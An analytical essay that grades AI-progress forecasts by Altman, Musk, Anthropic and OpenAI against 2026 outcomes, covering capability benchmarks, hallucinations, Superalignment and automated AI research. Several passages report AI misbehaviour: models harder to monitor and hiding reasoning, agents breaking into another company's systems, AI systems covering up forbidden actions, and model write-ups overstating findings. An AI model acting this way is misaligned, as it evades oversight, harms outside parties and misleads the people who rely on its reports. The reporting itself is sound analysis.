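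The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-5's score of 150 is one of the scale's fixed points, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Since the first reasoning models were released in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

| Model | Released | Score | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
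| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | before this trend |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 147.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 |

GPT-5 was almost 24 points better than GPT-4, but OpenAI's earlier releases had already delivered about 90% of that gain. GPT-5 was 2.5 points better than o3-pro, which people had been using for two months, and the trend adds roughly that much in two months.

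GPT-5's place on the line is weak evidence by itself. Epoch included GPT-5 when it fitted the line, and the 90% range for GPT-5's release date runs from 147.4 to 153.5, so a model no better than o3-pro would also have counted as on trend. GPT-6 Astra is a better test, because Epoch fitted the line using only models released by June 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives its score as 166. Epoch's occasional recalculations can move scores by a point or so, but a prediction in August 2025 that progress had stopped would have been about 16 points too low a year later.

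The index doesn't include GPT-3, so Altman's forecast has to be checked against another measure. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, in terms of how long they take a human. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI reports that this length grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That is 5.2 doublings in about 33 months, then 4.6 doublings in about 29 months, or about one doubling every six months in both periods. Altman's forecast was close, at least on this measure.

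Altman was right even though OpenAI didn't repeat the increase in pretraining compute that had produced the earlier jumps. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes Rohan Pandey, who worked on the model, as saying that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about a hundred times more pretraining compute than the model before, and that GPT-5 did not. Understanding AI argues that disappointment was inevitable after three such consequential releases, whatever Altman said in publicity, though the publicity probably added to it. Two months before the launch, Altman had given a better guide to how GPT-5 would feel, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

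### Agents at work

In January 2025, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and that they might "materially change the output of companies" (quoted in VentureBeat). Two weeks later, as rumours spread that OpenAI had already built human-level AI, he told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold (Fortune, 2025).

AI Forecast Ledger grades the statement as missed. That grade is a little harsh for the first claim, since coding agents did become useful in 2025. By June, Altman was writing that the year had seen "the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", though he didn't mention the output of companies.

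Sam Altman predicted that AI agents "may" materially change the output of companies in 2025. There is little evidence that they had done so by December. Dario Amodei put the overall speed-up at Anthropic in late 2025 at only about 5%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that AI failed every task when a researcher at Epoch tried to hand over his own work to it in February 2026. Because Altman said only "may", this evidence counts less against his prediction than it would against a firm one.

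### Musk's moving deadline

Musk, who runs xAI, predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. jessicata calls the prediction mostly false and says AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. In 2025 Musk said that "digital superintelligence", which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and would otherwise come "next year for sure".

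That gives Musk until 31 December 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch tested six models, including the two at the top of its index, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. AI is now far better than almost everyone at some things, but Musk's definition covers everything.

The second miss scores much worse because of his wording. If "probably" meant 70%, the 2024 forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49. "For sure", taken literally, means 100%, so that forecast gets the worst possible Brier score, 1, and an infinitely bad log score. Someone who postpones the same prediction by a year each time it fails may well be right eventually, but each miss still counts in their forecasting record.

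### Hallucinations

In June 2023 Altman told an audience in Delhi that it would take about a year and a half to two years to make hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, much less of a problem. He thought people would no longer be talking about them by then. The same month Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI and now leads Microsoft's AI division, predicted that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025.

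Whether they were right depends on what people ask the models. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations in 2026, OpenAI's automated grader flagged fabricated facts in about 0.3% of GPT-5.4's replies. But the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) asks models hard factual questions and measures how often, when they fail to answer correctly, they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. This hallucination rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, and 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

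Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 92%, it gives wrong answers to about 37 of the other 40 and declines to answer three. At 51%, it gives about 20 wrong answers. More than a year after Altman's deadline, a leading model still gave a wrong answer almost every time it didn't have the right one. Suleyman's forecast clearly failed. Altman's "much better place" is vague enough to be consistent with the low rate in ordinary chats, but he was wrong that people would stop talking about the problem.

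The forecasts may have been early by about two years. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried Anthropic's newest model before its November 2026 launch. He writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the gaps in the model's abilities are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations.

### Novel insights in 2026

*Thanks For the Memos* called Altman's June 2025 forecast bold when he published it, with the caveats that he said "may" in his prediction about robots and that the forecast's boldness depended on what he meant by his terms. For example, a generous grader could have found a "novel insight" in almost any chatbot conversation.

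The 2026 results meet a much stricter standard. OpenAI's AI proved a result about Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside the atom. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists affirmed the computer-checked version and that the written proof is 1,147 pages long. According to another issue of the same newsletter, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved an 18-year-old conjecture in quantum computing by its third day. OpenAI also published two new results on the gaps between prime numbers when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

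People posed these questions, but a conjecture that experts have failed to prove for 18 years probably needs a new idea, and Altman didn't promise that AI would come up with the questions itself. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has set a higher bar for human-level AI. He says it should come up with important hypotheses of its own, which in 2025 he thought was three to five years away.

OpenAI's official forecast, made five months after Altman's, was much too cautious. The company expected only "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, saying its research progress appeared to indicate this. Its staff could see unreleased models but still expected major results about two years later than they came. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, got this right from outside the labs, saying in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians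 were likely within a year.

The third part of Altman's forecast, that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world", is still open.

### The reception of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a research preview. The Atlantic later reported that employees had bet on how many people would be using it by the end of the first week. The highest guess was too low by a factor of at least ten.

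OpenAI's staff knew what ChatGPT could do, and this may have misled them. They had finished the main phase of GPT-4's training months earlier, so ChatGPT, which ran on a version of GPT-3.5, must have looked weak in comparison. Obsolete suggests that insiders may have seen GPT-4's release as the more significant event. The public, which had never seen GPT-4, compared ChatGPT with earlier chatbots.

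In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman describes how unprepared the company was for its growth. OpenAI had to immediately learn the skills needed to go "from nothing to a massive company". A model's benchmark scores did little to help OpenAI predict how many people would want to talk to it.

### Too far ahead to catch

In spring 2023 Anthropic was trying to raise up to $5 billion over two years. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* summarises the company's pitch to investors, which TechCrunch obtained. Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. "Ten times more capable" can't be measured, but by October 2024 Anthropic's best public model was 8 points above GPT-4 on Epoch's index.

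The pitch also argued that coming models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best ones in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles. So far no company has kept a lead for long. By Epoch's figures, first place changed six times among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between March 2025 and September 2026.

Companies that let anyone download their models have stayed close to the leaders too. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to pass that score, in March, so Moonshot was a little over four months behind. By the same method, its best model in November 2025 had been almost seven months behind. The uncertainty in each score is equivalent to about two months either way, so the gap may not have shrunk, but there is no sign that the leaders pulled away.

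Anthropic may have meant only that newcomers would be unable to catch up. That fits Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, whose Medium 3.5 scored 142.5 in April 2026, a level OpenAI had passed 16 months earlier. It does not fit Moonshot, which is just as young. The prediction could still come true, since the "subsequent cycles" have barely begun and some evaluators think Anthropic's pace of progress has recently doubled. Anthropic was also asking investors for billions, which gave it an obvious reason to say that rivals would soon be unable to catch up.

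### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic's expectation that powerful AI will emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027" has a few months left to run. jessicata quotes four parts of the definition:

1. It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines.
2. It can use every interface available to a person doing digital work.
3. It can reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks.
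4. It can interface with the physical world.

Models probably meet the first standard in mathematics, and they are also strong in some sciences. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of scientific research tasks and second to Claude Fable 5.2 on physics reasoning. "Most disciplines" is a much larger claim. Mollick judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets an easier standard, matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. If that is right, Fable 5.2 doesn't yet match Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

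One of jessicata's readers pointed out that Anthropic hadn't predicted Nobel-level discoveries, which take years. On that reading, the AI needs to do only what a laureate could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks. That forecast is easier to meet, but most of Epoch's tasks are also that long, and the best models averaged only 65% on its marking scheme in October.

The second part is the furthest from being met. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary software, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task. A model that fails more than a quarter of such tasks cannot yet use "all interfaces".

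The quantum computing proof shows that an AI can work productively on a hard problem for days, so the third part is at least partly met. It is less clear whether models can do the same for weeks, or on work that a computer can't check along the way.

The physical part of Anthropic's prediction is easy to meet if it means that a model can control a machine at all. Artificial Analysis has an early benchmark of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on it. The firm is already adding harder tasks. If Anthropic meant that the AI could run a laboratory without help, a score on an early benchmark is not enough to show that the prediction has been met.

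Anthropic also wrote that such systems would "emerge", which could include systems that the public can't use. The model behind the quantum proof was unreleased, so the company could know that the forecast had come true before anyone else did. If "early 2027" ends in March and a single system must meet all four parts of the forecast, the forecast will probably fail on computer use, even if that system can prove theorems that no laureate could.

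## Dated targets for alignment and for automating AI research

Labs also set deadlines for their own research. Whether a lab meets a deadline depends partly on how hard it tries, and it can abandon the work. OpenAI has published the best-known examples. It aimed to solve the alignment of superhuman AI (making such systems do what people intend) by July 2027, and to automate AI research in two steps, by September 2026 and March 2028.

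### The Superalignment goal

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". OpenAI thought AI much smarter than people could arrive within the decade, and admitted it had no way to control such AI. The company's methods relied on people judging what a model did, and people can't reliably judge work they don't understand.

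The team did not expect to solve the whole problem by hand. It wanted to build a trustworthy AI that was about as good at alignment research as a person, and then use it to solve the rest, as the host explains in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI described three steps towards the first such researcher:

1. Train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to judge them, and study how the training carries over to tasks that nobody can check.
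2. Search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. Deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether the checks catch them.

OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said it was "not guaranteed to succeed", but was optimistic that a focused effort could solve the problem. Leike told an interviewer that summer that the team had "a real angle of attack", but neither he nor OpenAI gave a probability of success.

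OpenAI said in a footnote that solving the problem included producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. This is a better criterion than most labs' targets have, because people outside the company decide whether it has been met. It is also hard to meet, since that community disagrees about a great deal and might take years to accept even a correct solution.

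### The promised computing power

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received that much. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company allotted the team far less in its quarterly budgets, and that senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

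One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year. OpenAI would then have owed the effort these amounts:

| Reading of the promise | Owed by mid-May 2024 | Owed by July 2027 |
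|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 17 units | 80 units |
| 5% every year | 4 units | 20 units |
| 1% a year for three years, then the rest | 1 unit | 20 units |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost no compute for ten months without breaking its promise. Kahn's sources agree that the team never got close to 20%, but the article doesn't give its actual share, so we can't tell whether it reached 5%.

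OpenAI promised the computing power for the problem of superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could try to count other teams' work up to July 2027. That would be a generous reading, because OpenAI described the new team as its main bet on the problem and then turned down that team's requests for chips. The people who joined because of the promise did not get what it led them to expect.

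### Ten months of a four-year programme

The team did publish research. Its best-known paper, from December 2023, studied whether a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The researchers trained a strong model on answers from a weak model, mistakes included, and measured how much of the strong model's ability came through:

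performance gap recovered = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

In an invented example, the weak model scores 60, and the strong model scores 90 when trained on correct answers but 75 when trained on the weak model's answers. The strong model has then recovered 15 of the 30 points between 60 and 90, or 50%. If it had copied the weak model's answers, including the mistakes, it would have scored 60 and recovered 0%.

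The programme ended in May 2024, when OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other groups. Sutskever's departure became public that month, and Leike resigned days later, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

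Five of Fortune's sources said access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman and staff forced the board to reinstate him. Another said chips had been scarce from the start. Either way, knowing the models did little to help Sutskever and Leike predict what would happen to their programme, because that depended on budgets and on who had influence inside the company.

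OpenAI had predicted that "a focused, concerted effort" could solve the problem in four years. The effort lasted ten months and was short of computing power, so missing the deadline would be little evidence that the prediction was wrong. Someone could have correctly predicted in 2023 that OpenAI would not carry out the plan, even if they thought the science was sound.

### Is the problem close to solved?

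Leike, now at Anthropic, reviewed the state of alignment in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. He was more optimistic than ever, but wrote that aligning superintelligence was still "an unsolved problem".

Leike's optimism was based on the models available at the time. Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment was an automated audit, in which one AI tries to make a model misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and another AI judges the result. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did much better on this audit than Opus 4 had six months earlier. Labs rarely disclose private forecasts that turned out too pessimistic, but Leike says he was nervous enough earlier in 2025 to write an internal memo about where things were heading, and that it "didn't age well".

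Leike called all this alignment "on easy mode" because people could still read and understand what the models did. In his view, the hard part starts when they can't. Anthropic had spent much of 2025 on ways to supervise "hard fuzzy tasks", where it is difficult to say what a good answer is, and had made little progress. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, had made a similar distinction two months earlier. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

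Leike still favours the 2023 plan. In his view, people need a model they can trust that is as good as they are at alignment research, and they don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They can check the model's work because it is in their own field. He thought such a model was "in sight". By then, Claude wrote almost all of his colleagues' research code and did most of the transcript reading.

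An experiment later that year supports him on part of this. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports how Claude Opus 4.8 worked as an automated alignment researcher on ten known kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. For each one, it searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, looked at the safety scores and tried again. Its best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting from the humans' ideas did not help Claude.

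But the experiment used failures that public benchmarks already measure. The three researchers chose them partly for that reason, and contrast them with tasks where a person has to judge the work and may be fooled. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though tools can now count common failures. Anthropic had previously used Claude to work on the Superalignment team's old question of how weak models can teach strong ones, where results can also be scored. So AI can already do the parts of alignment research that can be scored, but the 2023 plan also depends on AI doing the rest.

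A reader of Leike's post raised a different objection. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle mistake without anyone noticing. Leike would presumably reply that people will read the work, and his case depends heavily on that.

Reading a model's answers and written reasoning has since become a less reliable way to check it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, is increasingly worried that people who rely on this alone will miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. Lindsey also reports that alignment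 training often generalizes poorly, and that AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they had been told not to take.

The second step of OpenAI's 2023 plan relied on looking inside models automatically. Lindsey's team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of models, and now concentrates on work likely to help within 6 to 18 months. That is a sensible response to urgent problems, but one would not expect it if the core problem were seven months from being solved.

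By its own standard, OpenAI will therefore almost certainly miss the July 2027 deadline. AI research moves fast enough that an automated researcher could produce a promising solution by then, but OpenAI would still have to persuade a community whose members at the leading labs were calling the problem unsolved in 2026.

### The automated research intern

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman set OpenAI the goals of building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and, by 2028, a "legitimate AI researcher" able to handle whole projects on its own (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*).

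On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that "can carry out" clearly specified research work "under human direction", including work that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI offered several kinds of evidence but set no pass mark, such as a share of these tasks that the system had to complete.

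Much of it was about how heavily staff used the agents. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a person worked, up from less than one before June. These numbers are large, but they measure inputs rather than results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

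OpenAI also had an AI grader examine researchers' requests and decide whether the agents had succeeded. Success generally rose between January and July, but in the previous six months people had still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Needing help doesn't count against the claim, because interns need it too.

Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of OpenAI's main internal channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because so few people came. This evidence is less formal but perhaps the most persuasive, because nobody produced it to show that a target had been met. However, it shows only that agents are good at fixing problems with OpenAI's own systems.

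In November, OpenAI published more exact success rates for agents completing tasks without human help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The first two rows below are OpenAI's estimates. The other two are a rough extrapolation that assumes each further doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same factor as the first doubling.

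| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 8 to 16 hours (extrapolated) | 7% | 25% |
| 16 to 32 hours (extrapolated) | 4% | 18% |

For October, the odds of success fall from 0.85:1 in the first row to 0.54:1 in the second, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by about 0.63. A task of "a few days" belongs in the last row, where agents would succeed on their own less than one time in five.

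Whether OpenAI met its goal therefore depends on what "can carry out" means. If it means sometimes, or with a person helping, OpenAI met the goal. OpenAI was still well short a month after the deadline if it means a researcher could hand over a three-day task and usually get it back finished. The first reading fits the words "under human direction" better, so the goal should probably count as met, though OpenAI itself chose the definition, ran the measurements and announced the result.

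The target was still fairly ambitious. On METR's measure, the length of task that the best models can complete half the time had been doubling about every six months. At that rate, it would grow about 3.6-fold in the 11 months between Altman's livestream and the end of September. To reach three-day tasks on schedule, agents would therefore have needed to handle tasks of nearly seven hours in October 2025. Five months later, OpenAI's agents completed only 13% of tasks of about that length unaided.

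OpenAI's figures suggest that progress then sped up. The agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. EconoTimes also reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the rise may not be purely a rise in ability. METR reached a similar view from its tests of public models, published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

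An average also doesn't show how much the agents' success varied by task. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded alone on 79% of requests to watch training runs for problems but only 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users, a pattern few human interns would show.

### Outsiders test the researcher, not the intern

Two groups outside the labs tested AI on open-ended research in 2026, and it performed poorly. People have read these results as evidence against the labs' claims. The results are much more relevant to the 2028 goal than to the one OpenAI says it has met.

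Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two good papers that had not yet been published, so no model could have seen the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power for each question, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the graders rejected both pieces of work.

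This design includes the open-ended part of research, which narrow tasks with a checkable answer leave out, and it avoids relying on ordinary peer reviewers, who are overworked and inconsistent. But two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge an answer harshly if it differs from their own.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, measured agents' success with a number instead of the authors' judgement. The agents had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. For example, if ordinary training scored 50 and the human method scored 60, GPT-5.6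 Sol's method would score 51.5.

The models' write-ups also overstated their findings, as the article's subtitle sums up: "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". This matters for OpenAI's figures because an AI grader decided which of its agents' tasks had succeeded. OpenAI tried to limit the problem by excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Epoch's test covers only one method and sets a high bar. The researchers chose a method good enough to be worth copying, and most human researchers would fail to invent one as good in the same time. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results can't show that they would have invented it.

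The engineering finding is the most relevant to the intern goal. OpenAI's definition requires well-defined tasks under human direction, and independent researchers watched agents do several days of such work on their own. The results are discouraging for the 2028 goal, though the agents in both tests were older than the best models of December 2026.

### What Anthropic's staff think

Anthropic has asked its own employees whether its models could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, a question close to OpenAI's. Until 2026, that capability was a threshold in its safety policy. Automated tests had become too easy to show whether a model had reached it, so Anthropic surveyed small groups of staff and published their answers in the system cards for new models.

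| Model | Date | People asked | Said the model could replace an entry-level researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 18 | 1 |

The questions were not identical. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked whether better tools could turn the model into a replacement within three months. For Mythos Preview, one person thought Anthropic already had a replacement, and four more gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one with three months' work on its tools. The average probability was therefore at least 17%, which is what it would be if everyone else had said 0%.

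The table alone is weak evidence of a change. Only one of the 52 answers was "yes", and it had a 35% chance of falling in the last survey by luck. A survey of 16 people with no "yes" answers is also consistent with up to 17% of similar staff believing it, by the same calculation used for jailbreak tests with no successes. The four people who gave even odds are better evidence that opinion was changing.

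The wording also mattered a great deal. When asked about Opus 4.6, some staff first gave answers that would have put it over the threshold, then withdrew them when Anthropic asked what they had meant. Anthropic suspected the same would happen if it followed up with staff about Mythos Preview, but it did not check. Follow-up questions can clear up real misunderstandings, but they are a problem if an employer asks them only of people whose answers would trigger expensive precautions.

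These employees had the best possible access to the model, and used it every day for the work in question, often before its release. They still disagreed about whether it could do a junior colleague's job, which suggests both that the job is poorly defined and that the model is hard to judge.

### Does the research go any faster?

A lab could automate a great deal of research work without getting results sooner. In October 2026, Google reported no significant speed-up, but a few weeks later Kavukcuoglu said that AI's help was a major factor in the lab's gains.

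Both statements could be true, since a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The October statement deserves more weight because it came with measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was talking to a journalist about a successful product. But neither includes a figure for how fast the lab would have moved without AI, which is needed to settle the question.

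OpenAI's position is in between. It says its findings fit the impression of many staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as measures such as the amount of code. Researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, but OpenAI had also bought much more computing power since 2025, so agents can't explain all of the increase.

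Staff at two labs have said what they would give up to keep their AI tools. In late 2025, according to Leike, alignment managers at Anthropic would have parted with 10% to 25% of their staff. In OpenAI's November 2026 report, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, and a fraction h is the most it would give up, the tools multiply each person's output by:

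1 / (1 − h)

The Anthropic answers then imply that tools made people 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive, and the OpenAI answer implies 1.7 times. These figures are probably too high, because losing a tenth of a team usually reduces its output by less than a tenth, and METR has found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them. The two groups also did different jobs. Even 1.7 times is much lower than the 3.1 agent workdays might suggest.

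### An automated researcher by March 2028

OpenAI's next goal needs a clearer test than its previous goal had. In 2025, Harvey's article described an AI that could run entire research projects autonomously. OpenAI now says it wants an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. The two descriptions are compatible, but a system that needs a person to correct it every day might fit only the second. In August 2026, high-level planning was still a minimal part of OpenAI's agents' output.

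Kirgis and colleagues' method would make a good test. If researchers with unpublished papers accepted an agent's answers about as often as they would accept a competent colleague's, it would be hard to deny that OpenAI had succeeded. People outside OpenAI would judge the results, and the company would not have to share any secrets.

Effort will also affect whether OpenAI meets this target, perhaps in the opposite direction from Superalignment. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to put resources into it, but says that it does not yet know how to fully automate AI research safely and will slow down or stop if it has to. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for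 AI companies to slow down voluntarily the same weekend OpenAI announced its research intern.

If OpenAI misses the date, it may therefore say that it chose to. A short restriction probably wouldn't be enough to explain a miss. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers quickly switched to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

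## Whether insiders forecast better than outsiders

No large study of AI forecasting scores lab employees separately, so most of the evidence on whether insiders do better is indirect. OpenAI's WildChat comparison comes closest to a direct measurement. Forecasts based on public conversations had errors about 1.4 times as large as those based on private ones, but the test covered only how often OpenAI's own models misbehave.

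### How much access should add

Buck Shlegeris's guess was that working at a frontier lab is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months ahead. If the same figure applied to forecasting models' abilities, the edge would be small. The best score on Epoch's index of capabilities rises by about 14 points a year, so 2.5 months is worth about 3 points. The length of task that models can complete doubles about every six months, so in 2.5 months it grows by a third:

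2^(2.5/6) = 1.33

According to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, and the public learned about it on 7 April. This gave Anthropic's staff a six-week head start on outsiders with that model.

Shlegeris was comparing lab employees with himself, and he hears a lot of gossip from researchers at the labs, so an outsider without those contacts would gain more than 2.5 months by joining one. But insiders can also misjudge their competitors. Shlegeris and his co-writer, Anders, say that the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was much better than most people expected, including employees of American labs. Shlegeris has also heard that when OpenAI was keeping its method for training reasoning models secret, it wrongly assumed that other companies already knew about it.

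The two expect the head start to keep shrinking in the short term. It could grow again if one lab pulled far enough ahead to keep its best models for its own research. In that case, a two-month head start would also cover more progress than it does now.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the first results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The published results compare superforecasters with experts. Some of the AI experts may have worked at labs, but the results don't show their accuracy separately.

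Overall, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. On AI, though, the experts did better. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
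| Score reached on MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |

The experts gave every outcome more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did, and their log scores were better by an average of 1.5 bits. But the experts were still badly wrong, and did worse than if they had said 50% each time. If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, that would have earned a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better, while the experts averaged 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82.

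The climate questions suggest why the experts forecast better than the superforecasters on AI but not overall. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts in the two fields were presumably different people, and there were only six questions, but this is the pattern we would expect if experts tend to be optimistic about their own subject.

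Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. A lab might therefore improve its forecasts more by combining many people's answers than by finding the right kind of expert.

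### A panel with few lab employees

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a larger project, known as LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its monthly surveys of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. LEAP pays participants more for accurate forecasts and tells them in advance how it will resolve each question.

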